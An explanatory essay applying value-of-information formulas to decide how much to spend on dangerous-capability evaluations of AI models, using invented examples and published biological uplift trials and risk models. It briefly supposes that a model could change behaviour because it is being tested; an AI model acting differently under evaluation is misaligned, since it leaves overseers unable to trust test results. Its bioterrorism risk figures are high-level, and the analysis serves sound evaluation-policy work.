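# Estimating the value of a better dangerous-capability evaluation before investing in it

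## What a better test is worth and how to calculate it

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. The tester gives the model tasks that stand in for the harmful activity and scores its answers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind uses these scores. The developer first decides what level of capability would make misuse possible, then ties that level to a score on the tasks. A model that reaches the score gets safeguards. If a model falls short, the developer can argue that safeguards are unnecessary because the model can't cause the harm.

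Several parties may use the same test result. A developer uses it to decide whether to release a model to everyone or limit access, and a regulator might use it to decide whether the model needs stricter access controls. A funder decides only whether to pay for the test, so what the funder gets for the money depends on what the developer or regulator then does. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) advises test designers to name the decision before they write any tasks. It also advises them to settle whether the result alone will determine the decision or experts will weigh it with other evidence, and to agree on the danger threshold in advance, since a dispute about the threshold does more damage once the scores are in.

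Gekker and colleagues point out that missing a dangerous capability can lead to a decision with grave consequences, and that an overly strict evaluation can needlessly limit a useful model. A more accurate test makes these errors rarer but usually costs more, because it requires more tasks, more expert time or trials with human participants. Whether the extra accuracy is worth the extra cost depends on the value of information, which is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it.

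### The method and its formulas

In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) worked out how to value an experiment before running it, a procedure they called preposterior analysis. The analyst lists the available acts, the possible states of the world, the available experiments and the results each could give. She assigns a number to how good or bad each outcome is and a probability to each state and result. For each possible result of an experiment, she finds the best act and its expected payoff. She then averages those payoffs, weighting each by the current probability of its result, and compares the average with the payoff of the best act available without the experiment.

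This method compares only a few acts that someone has first picked by judgment, and Raiffa and Schlaifer did not claim that it finds the best of all possible courses of action. For an AI release, a calculation with two acts leaves out the developer's other options, such as delaying, retraining the model or releasing it in stages.

For a test with two possible results, a flag or a clean result, the calculation needs a handful of quantities.

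- The **prior** is the probability of a dangerous capability before the test.
- **Sensitivity** is the chance that the test flags a model that has the capability.
- **Specificity** is the chance that the test clears a model that lacks it.
- The **likelihood ratio** of a result is how much more probable that result is if the model is dangerous than if it is not. For a flag it equals sensitivity / (1 − specificity). For a clean result it equals (1 − sensitivity) / specificity.

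The odds of danger are the probability of danger divided by the probability of safety. By Bayes' rule, the odds after the test equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio of the result.

Each value is a difference between expected losses. L(d, θ) is the loss from decision d when the truth is θ, E is a probability-weighted average, and min is the smallest value over the available decisions. The formulas below are equivalent to those in *Value of Information* (Jackson, Presanis and colleagues, 2017), which traces the concepts to Raiffa and Schlaifer.

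The **expected value of perfect information** (EVPI) is the value of learning the truth for certain:

EVPI = min E[L(d, θ)] − E[min L(d, θ)]

The **expected value of sample information** (EVSI) is the value of one specific, imperfect test that gives a result y:

EVSI = min E[L(d, θ)] − E[min E[L(d, θ) | y]]

The **expected value of partial perfect information** (EVPPI) is the value of learning one uncertain quantity φ for certain while the others stay uncertain:

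EVPPI = min E[L(d, θ)] − E[min E[L(d, θ) | φ]]

All three begin with the same term, the expected loss of the best decision on present knowledge, but differ in what the decision maker learns before choosing. EVPI is an upper limit on the value of any test, and EVPPI is an upper limit on the value of a test that informs only φ. Subtracting the study's cost, in the same units as the losses, from EVSI gives what Jackson and colleagues call the expected net benefit of sampling. A study is worth buying when this net benefit is positive.

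### A worked example

Suppose a developer has a new model and puts the prior probability that it is dangerous at 0.3. The developer can release it freely or restrict the release with costly safeguards or limited access. Free release of a dangerous model costs 100 units. Restricted release of a safe model costs 20, for the safeguards and the lost use. The other two outcomes cost nothing. These figures are invented. A unit could be a million dollars or any other measure, as long as the price of the test is in the same unit.

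Without a test, the expected loss is 0.3 × 100 = 30 for free release and 0.7 × 20 = 14 for restricted release, so the developer restricts. With perfect information, it would restrict only dangerous models and lose nothing. The EVPI is therefore 14 units, and no test can be worth more than that for this decision.

Test A has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9. The table splits the expected loss of each decision by test result. For instance, the top left entry is the probability that the model is dangerous and test A flags it (0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21), times 100.

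| Decision | Test A flags the model | Test A clears the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free release | 21.0 | 9.0 | 30.0 |
| Restricted release | 1.4 | 12.6 | 14.0 |
| Better choice for each result | 1.4 (restrict) | 9.0 (release) | 10.4 |

If test A returns a flag, the developer restricts release, as it would have done without the test. If the result is clean, it releases the model freely instead. The expected loss falls from 14 to 10.4, so test A has an EVSI of 3.6.

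Test B has the same specificity and a sensitivity of 0.9. The probability that a model is dangerous and the test misses it falls from 0.09 with test A to 0.03 with test B, so the 9.0 in the table falls to 3.0 and the total to 4.4. Test B is therefore worth 9.6 units per decision, 6.0 more than test A. If the developer will use the test once, it should pay up to 6.0 units more for test B. If the test will serve ten similar releases, the limit rises to 60, provided that the prior, the losses and the accuracy hold for all ten.

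The entire gain here comes from clean results, because a flag only confirms a choice the developer had already made. Test A gives a clean result 72% of the time, which saves 5.0 units, and test B gives one 66% of the time, which saves about 14.5. *Beyond expected values* (2023) similarly values positive and negative results separately in a conservation problem, where managers can test for a disease before acting to protect frogs from an outbreak.

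So long as the developer would restrict without a test and after a flag, the EVSI reduces to one line:

EVSI = 12.6 − 30 × (1 − sensitivity), or zero if that is negative

The 12.6 is what the developer saves by not restricting the safe models that the test clears, and the other term is the expected harm from the dangerous models that it misses. At a specificity of 0.9, the two are equal when sensitivity is 0.58. Below that, the chance of danger after a clean result is too high for free release, so the developer restricts every model whatever its result, and the test is worth nothing. The value of an improvement therefore depends on where it starts. Raising sensitivity from 0.4 to 0.6 is worth 0.6 units, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 is worth 6 units.

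Likelihood ratios lead to the same cut-off. The loss ratio, which is the loss from releasing a dangerous model freely divided by the loss from restricting a safe one, is 100 / 20 = 5, so the developer should release freely only when the odds of danger are below 1 to 5, or 0.2. The prior odds are 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43, so a clean result needs a likelihood ratio below about 0.47 to justify free release. Both tests meet this threshold, with ratios of 0.33 for test A and 0.11 for test B. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) derives this rule in general form for adversarial tests of AI models.

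Specificity matters less in this example. If test A kept its sensitivity of 0.7 but never flagged a safe model, its value would rise from 3.6 to 5.0. That gain of 1.4 is less than a quarter of what test B adds, because a missed danger is five times as bad as a needless restriction.

### How the answer moves with the prior and with the user

Of these figures, the prior of 0.3 is the one a developer and others are least likely to agree on. The values for different priors, with the other figures unchanged, are as follows.

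| Prior | Best decision without a test | EVPI | Value of test A | Value of test B | Value of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Free release | 5.0 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.10 | Free release | 10.0 | 5.2 | 7.2 | 2.0 |
| 0.30 | Restricted release | 14.0 | 3.6 | 9.6 | 6.0 |
| 0.50 | Restricted release | 10.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.70 | Restricted release | 6.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At low priors the roles of the two results reverse, because the developer would release freely without a test and only a flag can change its decision. At a prior of 0.7 neither test is accurate enough to make free release acceptable. EVPI is largest at a prior of one in six, where the two decisions have equal expected losses, but the improvement from test A to test B is worth most at a prior of about 0.38, where test A has just stopped being useful but test B is still useful. A high EVPI is therefore a poor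 guide to whether a particular upgrade is worth its cost.

The value of a better test also depends on whose losses are counted. Suppose a developer would bear only 40 of the 100 units of harm, with the rest falling on the public. Its expected loss is 12 from free release and still 14 from restricted release, so without a test it would release freely. Test A is then worth 7.0 units to it and test B 9.4. The improvement is worth 2.4 units to the developer, compared with 6.0 to a regulator who counts all the harm and makes the release decision itself. This developer would underinvest in the better test even if it did the calculation perfectly.

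EVPPI needs a second uncertain quantity. Suppose the harm from releasing a dangerous model is equally likely to be 50 or 150 units, independently of whether the model is dangerous, so the average is still 100. If the harm is 50, free release has an expected loss of 15, which is still more than the 14 from restriction. If it is 150, the case for restriction is stronger. The developer restricts either way, so a study of how bad the harm would be has an EVPPI of zero, even though the harm is uncertain by a factor of three. If the range widens to 20 or 180, the low value would justify free release, with an expected loss of 6 compared with 14 for restriction. That saves 8 units half the time, so the EVPPI is 4 units.

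### Results that change no decision

Each zero above has the same cause. According to Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge*, the gain from a free experiment is generally zero only if every result leads to the same act or the decision maker is already certain of the result. Otherwise, the gain is positive. This condition does not depend on how much anyone learns about the world.

*Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) illustrates this rule by applying EVPI and EVSI to business pilots of AI systems, with synthetic figures throughout. One candidate is an agent that would issue customer refunds on its own. A live pilot would cost $200,000, and perfect information about whether to expand it would be worth at most $88,629, so no pilot design at that price could pay for itself. A $15,000 trial would record the agent's errors but not the money it saves, so its EVSI for the question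 of savings is zero. The trial might still be worth running for what the error rate shows about risk, a benefit that Srivastava mentions but does not price.

In one case, a company considers a pilot of a refund agent that acts only after a person approves. The pilot costs $140,000 and has a calculated EVSI of $335,104, so it appears worth running. But the company's risk rules forbid the planned expansion whatever the pilot shows, so the calculated value depends on a decision the company cannot make. Srivastava therefore recommends redesigning the project before reconsidering the pilot. A funder could similarly overvalue a dangerous-capability evaluation by computing its EVSI without checking what the developer's own rules allow.

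Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, prove a version of the rule for companies that monitor an AI agent in use. If a company can't adjust its repairs to what the evaluation finds, because it has no engineers to spare or has fixed its repair schedule in advance, the evaluation has no value and the company loses whatever it spent on it. The value also depends on how many repairs the company can make. In their example, exactly one of two equally likely faults is present, the fault costs 10 and a repair costs 1. A company that can make two repairs would make both if it had no evaluation, so knowing which fault is real saves it 1. A company that can make only one repair would have to guess, so the same knowledge saves it 5 on average. A regulator with one enforcement team may therefore gain more from an accurate test than a regulator with ten.

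### Why information cannot have negative value, and when it can

In the example, a test's value can be zero but never negative. Without the test, the developer has to pick one row of the table for test A and accept both of its entries. With the test, it can pick the smaller entry in each column. Choosing column by column can never give a larger total than choosing a single row, since the developer could always pick the same row in both columns. Skyrms presents the general proof, published by I. J. Good in 1967, which rests on the same inequality. Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in two unpublished manuscript pages in the 1920s.

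A similar argument lets us rank some tests without knowing the prior or the losses. Anyone with test B can imitate test A by reporting a flag 77.5% of the time when test B flags and 2.5% of the time when it clears. These reports have exactly test A's sensitivity and specificity, so test B must be worth at least as much as test A to every user who treats its results correctly. No such ranking exists when one test has the better sensitivity and the other the better specificity. For example, a test with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6 is worth 5.4 units at a prior of 0.3, more than test A. At a prior of 0.1, it is worth 1.8 units, compared with 5.2 for test A.

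The theorem has conditions, and for AI tests several of them are doubtful.

The information has to be free. That is a matter of bookkeeping, since the analyst subtracts the cost afterwards.

The experiment must not alter what it measures or what the decision maker can do next. Skyrms gives an example of breaking this condition from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure. A capability test could break it if the test's questions leaked and later models were trained on them. The condition also fails when a model or its developer changes behaviour because of the test. The proof covers one decision maker facing a world that does not react.

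The decision maker must know how accurate the test is. They must also update by Bayes' rule, then take the best act, and expect to do both. Suppose a developer believes it has test A, but the real sensitivity is 0.4. It would release after every clean result, for an expected loss of 19.4. Skipping the test and restricting would have an expected loss of 14.

Whoever estimates the test's value must also have the same prior as whoever will read the result. *Evaluating the relative contribution of data sources in a Bayesian analysis* (2020) lists this requirement among the limitations of the standard EVSI, which uses one prior and one statistical model both to plan the study and to analyse it. Funders and developers can easily have different priors. A funder with a prior of 0.3 would calculate that test B is worth 9.6 units. But if the developer's prior is 0.02, the developer will release the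 model freely even after a flag, so the test is worth nothing to the funder.

The last condition is that the decision maker holds beliefs as single probabilities and maximises expected utility in the standard way. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that under the plausible rules for deciding with imprecise beliefs, the theorem does not carry over to people who hold them, such as someone who will say only that the prior lies between 0.05 and 0.5. A developer's honest prior about dangerous capabilities may well be imprecise, in which case the table of priors above is a better summary than any one of its rows. The theorem also fails in evidential decision theory, which judges an act partly by what the act indicates about the world, though few developers have this problem. Skyrms describes an agent of this kind who refuses a free look into a box because the choice the agent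 would make afterwards would be bad news about what the box holds.

### Published calculations for AI tests

No published study appears to do this calculation for a real dangerous-capability evaluation, with an estimated prior, a measured accuracy, costs for both kinds of error and a price. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) covers a similar subject. It formally models what such testing reveals about the dangerous capabilities of frontier AI systems, and argues that investment in testing is very small compared with the value of the information. The model covers one kind of information, an estimated lower bound on what the systems can do.

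Srivastava's method is closer. In one of the paper's models, a company must decide whether to expand an AI system whose safety depends on a control that blocks unsafe actions. The company's prior is centred on the control blocking 70% of them, and expansion would bring an operating gain of $1.5 million. The proposed test plants 59 unsafe actions and counts how many get through. The EVPI is $1,139,964 and the EVSI of that test is $364,648, so a budget set from the EVPI could be three times what the test is worth. The model has the same structure as a safety test before a release. Its inputs are made up, as in the running example.

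Zhang and Esposito used real spending figures to study the value of evaluating an AI agent that conducts job interviews for a recruitment company. The evaluations measured whether the agent worked properly, not whether it could cause severe harm. The company paid raters $7,806 a month to score recorded interviews. In September 2026 it received 428 fewer interview-related support tickets than expected from May's ratio of interview-related to technical-issue tickets. Zhang and Esposito could not tell how much of this reduction the evaluations had caused, because all of the agent's work had been evaluated and there was nothing to compare it with. They instead calculated how much of the reduction the evaluations would have to cause to pay for themselves. If a ticket costs the company $100 to handle, that share is at least 18%, and engineers can judge whether this is plausible even when the data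 cannot settle it.

The same method works for dangerous-capability evaluations whose accuracy nobody has measured yet. If a new test with a specificity of 0.9 would cost 3 units more than test A and be used for one decision, it needs a sensitivity of 0.8 to break even. The funder can then ask the people who would build it whether 0.8 is realistic.

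## Pricing a biological uplift trial from expected deaths

The running example measures losses in invented units, but pricing a real test requires an estimate of the harm the dangerous capability would do. A published estimate exists for one kind of biological attack. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) calculates how much more likely an engineered epidemic would become if an uplift trial gave a worrying result. Uplift is how much more a person achieves with an AI model than without it. An uplift trial measures this by randomly assigning people to work with or without the model and comparing how many succeed.

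Righetti, a researcher at the nonprofit GovAI, considers only "lone wolves", meaning up to five people acting without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation. He counts their attack as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years. He leaves out state programmes, larger groups and anthrax, so he suggests reading his totals as a lower bound on the biological risk from such AI systems.

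### From a trial result to expected deaths

The model multiplies six quantities. Four of them vary by education, so Righetti estimates them separately for biologists with a laboratory PhD, for people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM graduates), and for everyone else. The table gives his central estimates, and an arrow marks each one he expects a dangerous AI system to change. The last row is the product of the four above it.

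| Quantity | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could synthesise a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| People per million who would try in a given year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
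| Attacks per century | 0.60 → 1.21 | 0.16 → 3.43 | 0.05 → 1.04 |

(Righetti's summary tables label the third row as the share who would be stopped, but his calculation uses it as the share who succeed.)

Together the three groups would make 0.8 attacks per century today and 5.7 with the AI system. The fifth quantity is the chance that an attack starts an epidemic, about 20%. Multiplying the attack rates by this chance gives an annual probability of an epidemic of 0.16% today and 1.1% with the AI system. Righetti's simulation, which draws each quantity from a range, gives 0.15% and 1.05%. The sixth quantity is the number of deaths in an epidemic, 2.5 million on average.

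The evidence behind these inputs is uneven. The number of people comes from American degree records and wealth surveys, scaled up to the world, and the number of deaths comes from the history of natural epidemics. For laboratory success, Righetti combined earlier expert estimates, a forecasting survey and error rates in other technical work, because he knew of no public study that had tested novices in a laboratory. The share who overcome practical obstacles is based partly on past plots to obtain chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The willingness to try is mostly judgment, informed by a comparison with rare acts of violence such as plots against American presidents, and he doubts that further research would narrow the estimate much. The 20% chance of an epidemic draws heavily on private conversations with experts.

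The arrows in the table depend on two test results. In a laboratory trial, the AI system must raise the share of STEM graduates who can synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. Judges appointed by the US national security community must also rate the attack plans that graduates write with its help as satisfactory. Righetti then assumes that the system would also help PhDs and others, and that more people without PhDs would try if success looked more likely. These assumptions account for much of the increase in risk. With his central figures, the 10-point rise among STEM graduates would by itself lift the annual risk from 0.16% to 0.47%, about a third of the full increase. A laboratory trial measures only the effect on STEM graduates, so the limit on its value is strictly an expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI).

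In Righetti's simulation, expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. He values each death at $8.75 million, in line with US government guidance, so the additional 12,000 deaths come to about $100 billion a year. The web page for GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives different figures from the report. It lists a rise in annual risk from 0.1% to 0.6%, equivalent to about 10,000 expected deaths or $120 billion a year.

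These numbers are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range is 0.15% to about 13% for the annual probability of an epidemic with the AI system, and about 1,200 to 305,000 for deaths per year. His range in dollars is $10 billion to $1 trillion.

Eleven reviewers, six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), made their own estimates after reading a draft. Their median estimate of the annual risk rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, the same figures as on the web page, and their median estimate of deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. Among the experts alone, estimated deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. For some inputs, one reviewer's range did not overlap with another's.

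Williams and colleagues (2025) ran a larger survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters for the Forecasting Research Institute. The closest comparable medians, as Righetti reports them, rise from 0.3% a year to about 2%. He suspects these are higher than his own estimates partly because they include epidemics caused by laboratory accidents. The risk rises six- or sevenfold in all three sets of estimates, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Righetti used answers from the Williams survey to set several of his inputs, and his reviewers had seen his numbers before giving theirs.

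### From expected deaths to a price

Suppose that a model with the capability would cause $120 billion of expected harm a year without safeguards. Safeguards would avert half of that harm, or $60 billion, and cost $5 billion a year. The share averted and the cost of the safeguards are invented. The decision maker is a regulator, or a developer that counts all the harm.

Without a test, safeguards are worth buying if the prior times $60 billion exceeds $5 billion, which happens above a prior of 8.3%. Below that point the decision maker goes without safeguards, and perfect information would gain $55 billion whenever the model turned out to be dangerous. Above it the decision maker buys safeguards, and perfect information would save their $5 billion cost whenever the model turned out to be safe. With p as the prior and amounts in billions of dollars a year:

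EVPI = the smaller of p × (60 − 5) and (1 − p) × 5

This gives $2.75 billion a year at a prior of 5% and $4 billion at 20%. The value peaks at about $4.6 billion, at the break-even prior of 8.3%. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the illustration | Break-even prior | EVPI at a prior of 5% ($bn a year) | EVPI at a prior of 20% ($bn a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 2.75 | 4.0 |
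| Harm of $100 billion, as in Righetti's report | 10% | 2.25 | 4.0 |
| 12,000 deaths valued at $3 million each | 28% | 0.65 | 2.6 |
| 2,000 extra deaths, from the expert reviewers' medians | 57% | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Harm of $10 billion, the low end of Righetti's range | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Harm of $1 trillion, the high end | 1% | 4.75 | 4.0 |
| Safeguards avert a quarter of the harm | 17% | 1.25 | 4.0 |
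| Safeguards cost $1 billion | 1.7% | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| Safeguards cost $20 billion | 33% | 2.0 | 8.0 |

The value of information can never exceed the cost of the safeguards, because a decision maker without the information can always buy them. At a prior of 20%, perfect information is worth $4 billion whether the harm is $100 billion or $1 trillion, because the decision maker would buy the safeguards in either case and the information can only save their cost. For a developer in this position, the value of a test depends heavily on the cost of the safeguards, which the developer can measure from its own accounts, and hardly at all on the questions that most divide biosecurity experts, such as how many people would attempt an attack.

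Below the break-even prior, the size of the harm does matter, and $120 billion may be too low. A value-of-information calculation requires means, but Righetti's figure of 2,000 deaths is the median of his simulation, and the 14,000 figure appears to be a median too. Multiplying his central estimates for the AI scenario, a 1.05% chance of an epidemic and 2.5 million deaths, gives more than 26,000 deaths a year. The $120 billion could also be too high, because $8.75 million per death is a rich-country figure, and Righetti accepts that lower values are defensible for a global estimate.

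### What a realistic trial could detect

No trial gives perfect information. The trial that defines Righetti's threshold would give 100 STEM graduates three months, $100,000 and access to a basic laboratory to try to produce live samples of a virus about as complex as influenza. One group would use the best AI systems, in versions that don't refuse risky requests. The other would have the internet and AI systems no better than those of 2023. In a harder trial, participants would have to find and equip their own garage laboratory and get past suppliers' customer checks.

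The argument for such a difficult trial is that easier tests overstate risk. A model that fails a written biology exam is probably safe, but one that passes may still be useless to someone with no laboratory experience. Decision makers know the exam has this low specificity, so a pass may not persuade them to pay for safeguards. A positive result from a difficult trial with a control group would be much harder to dismiss. The control group matters because if both groups succeed, the AI model adds little to the risk and safeguards on it would avert little harm.

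But a hard trial can easily miss real uplift, because so few people succeed. If Righetti's trial puts 50 people in each group and the true success rates are 1% and 11%, as in his model, the control group would probably have no successes or one, and the AI group five or six. An exact significance test at the 5% level would detect this difference only about half the time. If the prior probability of danger is 20%, a trial with a sensitivity of 0.5 is worth nothing in the illustration, because safeguards would be worth buying even after a null result, which would leave an 11% chance of danger. If the prior is 5%, the trial is worth about $1.4 billion a year, all of it from cases where it flags danger.

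*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind so far, which met the same difficulty. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions to work alone through tasks that model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. One group of 77 could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous content switched off, while the other 76 people had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

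The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI models did so (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks, which they had not planned in advance, and estimated an uplift of 1.42 times on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked and succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

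Hong and colleagues designed the trial to have a 90% chance of detecting the effect they expected. They assumed completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, while experts and superforecasters in a companion survey predicted 12% without AI and 27% with it. Because the actual rates were much lower, the trial had only about a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success and a 36% chance of detecting a doubling. From a base of 6.6%, tripling the odds would raise the completion rate by about 11 percentage points, close to Righetti's threshold, and doubling them would raise it by about 6.

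These percentages can serve as sensitivities in the illustration. Every row of the next table assumes that the evaluation would falsely flag 5% of safe models and that the capability would cause $120 billion of harm.

| Trial | Sensitivity | EVSI at a prior of 5% ($bn a year) | EVSI at a prior of 20% ($bn a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 0.90 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| As run, if dangerous uplift triples the odds | 0.73 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
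| As run, if dangerous uplift doubles the odds | 0.36 | 0.8 | 0 |

At a prior of 20%, pricing the trial from its design would have overestimated its value by at least a factor of three. The error came from the forecast of how many novices would succeed without AI. A larger pilot study could have corrected that forecast, and Hong and colleagues recommend such pilots for future work. The cost of the trial hardly matters at this scale. If each of the 100 participants in Righetti's design spent $100,000, the total would be $10 million, little more than 1% of the smallest non-zero value in the table.

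### What the interval could change in a decision

The pooled estimate can also be used in Righetti's model, assuming that the uplift on a typical task carries over to a STEM graduate's chance of synthesising a virus and that nothing else changes. An uplift of 1.42 times raises that chance from 1% to 1.4%, and the central figures then give an extra harm of about $2.9 billion a year. At the top of the interval, the chance is 2.6% and the extra harm is about $11 billion. Safeguards that cost $5 billion and avert half of the extra harm would save $1.4 billion in the first case and $5.5 billion in the second, so they would pay for themselves only at the very top of the interval.

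On this reading, the trial suggests that the threat from lone wolves alone doesn't justify spending $5 billion on safeguards for the models it tested, but this conclusion is fragile. If uplift at the top of the interval also doubled the number of STEM graduates willing to try, as Righetti assumes in his scenario, the extra harm would be about $29 billion and the safeguards would clearly be worth having. Laboratory trials don't measure that willingness. The uplift could also compound over the several tasks that an attacker must complete, although Hong and colleagues found no sign of this. They estimated an uplift of 1.32 times for finishing all three core tasks, slightly below the figure for a single task.

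The evidence is weaker still for later models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst-case risk from frontier AI. They supplied the laboratory and materials and let participants do the tasks separately, so real attackers would face obstacles that the trial removed. But models have improved since the trial, and people are getting better at using them. The trial ended in August 2025, and the paper is dated February 2026. A result that applies to only six months of a model's use is worth half the annual figures above.

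There appears to be no published laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. Tests on a computer are quicker to repeat, but they may not measure the same thing. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without AI models on written and coding problems. Access to the models raised average accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On one test of virology knowledge, the average score rose from 0.051 to 0.277.

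These gains are far larger than anything in the laboratory trial, where both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different tasks, but it suggests that a computer-based test could flag models that give little help in the laboratory. A funder who took the computer result as a measure of laboratory uplift would pay for safeguards that the laboratory result does not support.

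### Why a developer would pay less than society

Suppose the decision maker is a developer that expects to bear only 10% of the harm, through lawsuits and lost business, rather than all of it as assumed so far. Safeguards then save it $6 billion if the model is dangerous, for the same $5 billion cost. At a prior of 5%, perfect information is worth $50 million a year to the developer and $2.75 billion to society. At 20%, it is worth $200 million and $4 billion. A developer that bears less than one-twelfth of the harm wouldn't install safeguards even if it were certain the model was dangerous, so the information is worth nothing to it.

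The private value of a trial can be negative if someone else acts on the result. Suppose a developer bears 5% of the harm and a regulator will impose safeguards if a trial shows danger. Each dangerous model that the trial exposes saves the developer $3 billion in harm but costs it $5 billion in safeguards. At a prior of 20%, the developer expects to lose $400 million a year from a perfect trial and would pay to avoid one. The same trial is worth $11 billion a year to society, because without it this developer would release the dangerous models unprotected. That value exceeds the cost of the safeguards. The cost limited the earlier values only because the decision maker in those cases was already choosing well for society.

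The developer's incentives change again if a rule already requires precautionary safeguards until a trial clears the model. It then saves $5 billion from every clean result, so it has a strong reason to pay for a trial but much less reason to pay for a sensitive one.

A trial also benefits others besides the developer that pays for it. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial could switch freely between the models of three competing companies, and the published result is as useful to those companies' rivals and to regulators as to the companies themselves. A single developer deciding whether to pay for such a trial would leave out most of that value. The funders of this trial included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several large developers support, and Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work.

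## Choosing which step of a risk model to test

The calculations so far treated danger as a single fact, but a funder usually has to choose between tests of different capabilities, such as knowing virology or coaching a novice at a laboratory bench. A risk model helps with this choice by breaking the harm into steps and giving each one a probability.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical risk model, which multiplies how often someone starts an attack by the chance that the whole sequence succeeds and by the harm a successful attack would do. If the attacker has to complete every step, the chance of success is the product of the steps' probabilities, each conditional on the attacker having completed the one before. If there are several routes to the same end, the attack fails only if all of them fail.

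EVPPI, the value of learning one uncertain quantity for certain, can then rank the steps by how much studying each could improve the decision. Griffin and Claxton (2007), in *Interpreting the Expected Value of Perfect Information About Parameters*, first require the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) for the whole decision to exceed the cost of the research.

### Two steps, one decision

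Suppose an AI model is dangerous only if it gives novices both the knowledge they need and practical help in the laboratory. The prior probability is 0.9 that it gives them the knowledge and 0.2 that it gives them the practical help, and the two are independent. As in the biological illustration, safeguards cost $5 billion a year and avert $60 billion of expected harm if the model is dangerous. These inputs are invented, except for the harm estimate behind the $60 billion.

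The chance that both steps hold is 0.18. Safeguards cost $5 billion and avert an average of $10.8 billion in losses, so the decision maker buys them, for a net gain of $5.8 billion. Perfect information would save the $5 billion in the 82% of cases where the model is safe, so the total EVPI is $4.1 billion.

Suppose the decision maker learns only about the hands-on step. In the 80% of cases where the model gives no practical help, the decision maker drops the safeguards and saves $5 billion. Otherwise the safeguards stay. The EVPPI is 0.8 × 5 = $4.0 billion. Learning only about the knowledge step changes the decision in the 10% of cases where the model lacks the knowledge, which is worth 0.1 × 5 = $0.5 billion.

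The two values add up to more than the total because they overlap. Once the hands-on question is answered, answering the knowledge question adds only $0.1 billion, because it matters only if the model does give practical help. A funder who can pay for the studies one at a time should therefore start with the hands-on step, then recalculate the value of the knowledge study before paying for it.

The ranking depends on the priors.

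| Prior for knowledge | Prior for hands-on help | Decision without a test | Total EVPI ($bn a year) | EVPPI of knowledge ($bn a year) | EVPPI of hands-on help ($bn a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | Safeguards | 4.1 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | No safeguards | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | Safeguards | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | Safeguards | 3.7 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

In the third row, a laboratory trial might have already shown strong practical help, so both questions are nearly settled, and knowledge is the less certain of the two. The last row might describe an attack that needs rare knowledge but only routine laboratory work. When an attack needs every step, and a study would settle whether one of them is true, studying the least probable step is always worth at least as much as studying any other.

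Alternative routes weaken this rule. Suppose a model could give practical help by text or by live video, each with an independent chance of about 0.11, so that the prior for the hands-on step is still 0.2. A perfect study of the text route alone would be worth nothing because, even if it ruled that route out, the video route would leave a 9.5% chance of danger, above the 8.3% at which safeguards become worthwhile.

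### What this means for more knowledge tests

Developers have mostly tested the knowledge step. Ho and Berg of the research institute Epoch AI reviewed the biological tests of eight AI companies in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025). Automatically graded question-and-answer benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg knew of nothing that xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had published about whether they tested for biological risk.

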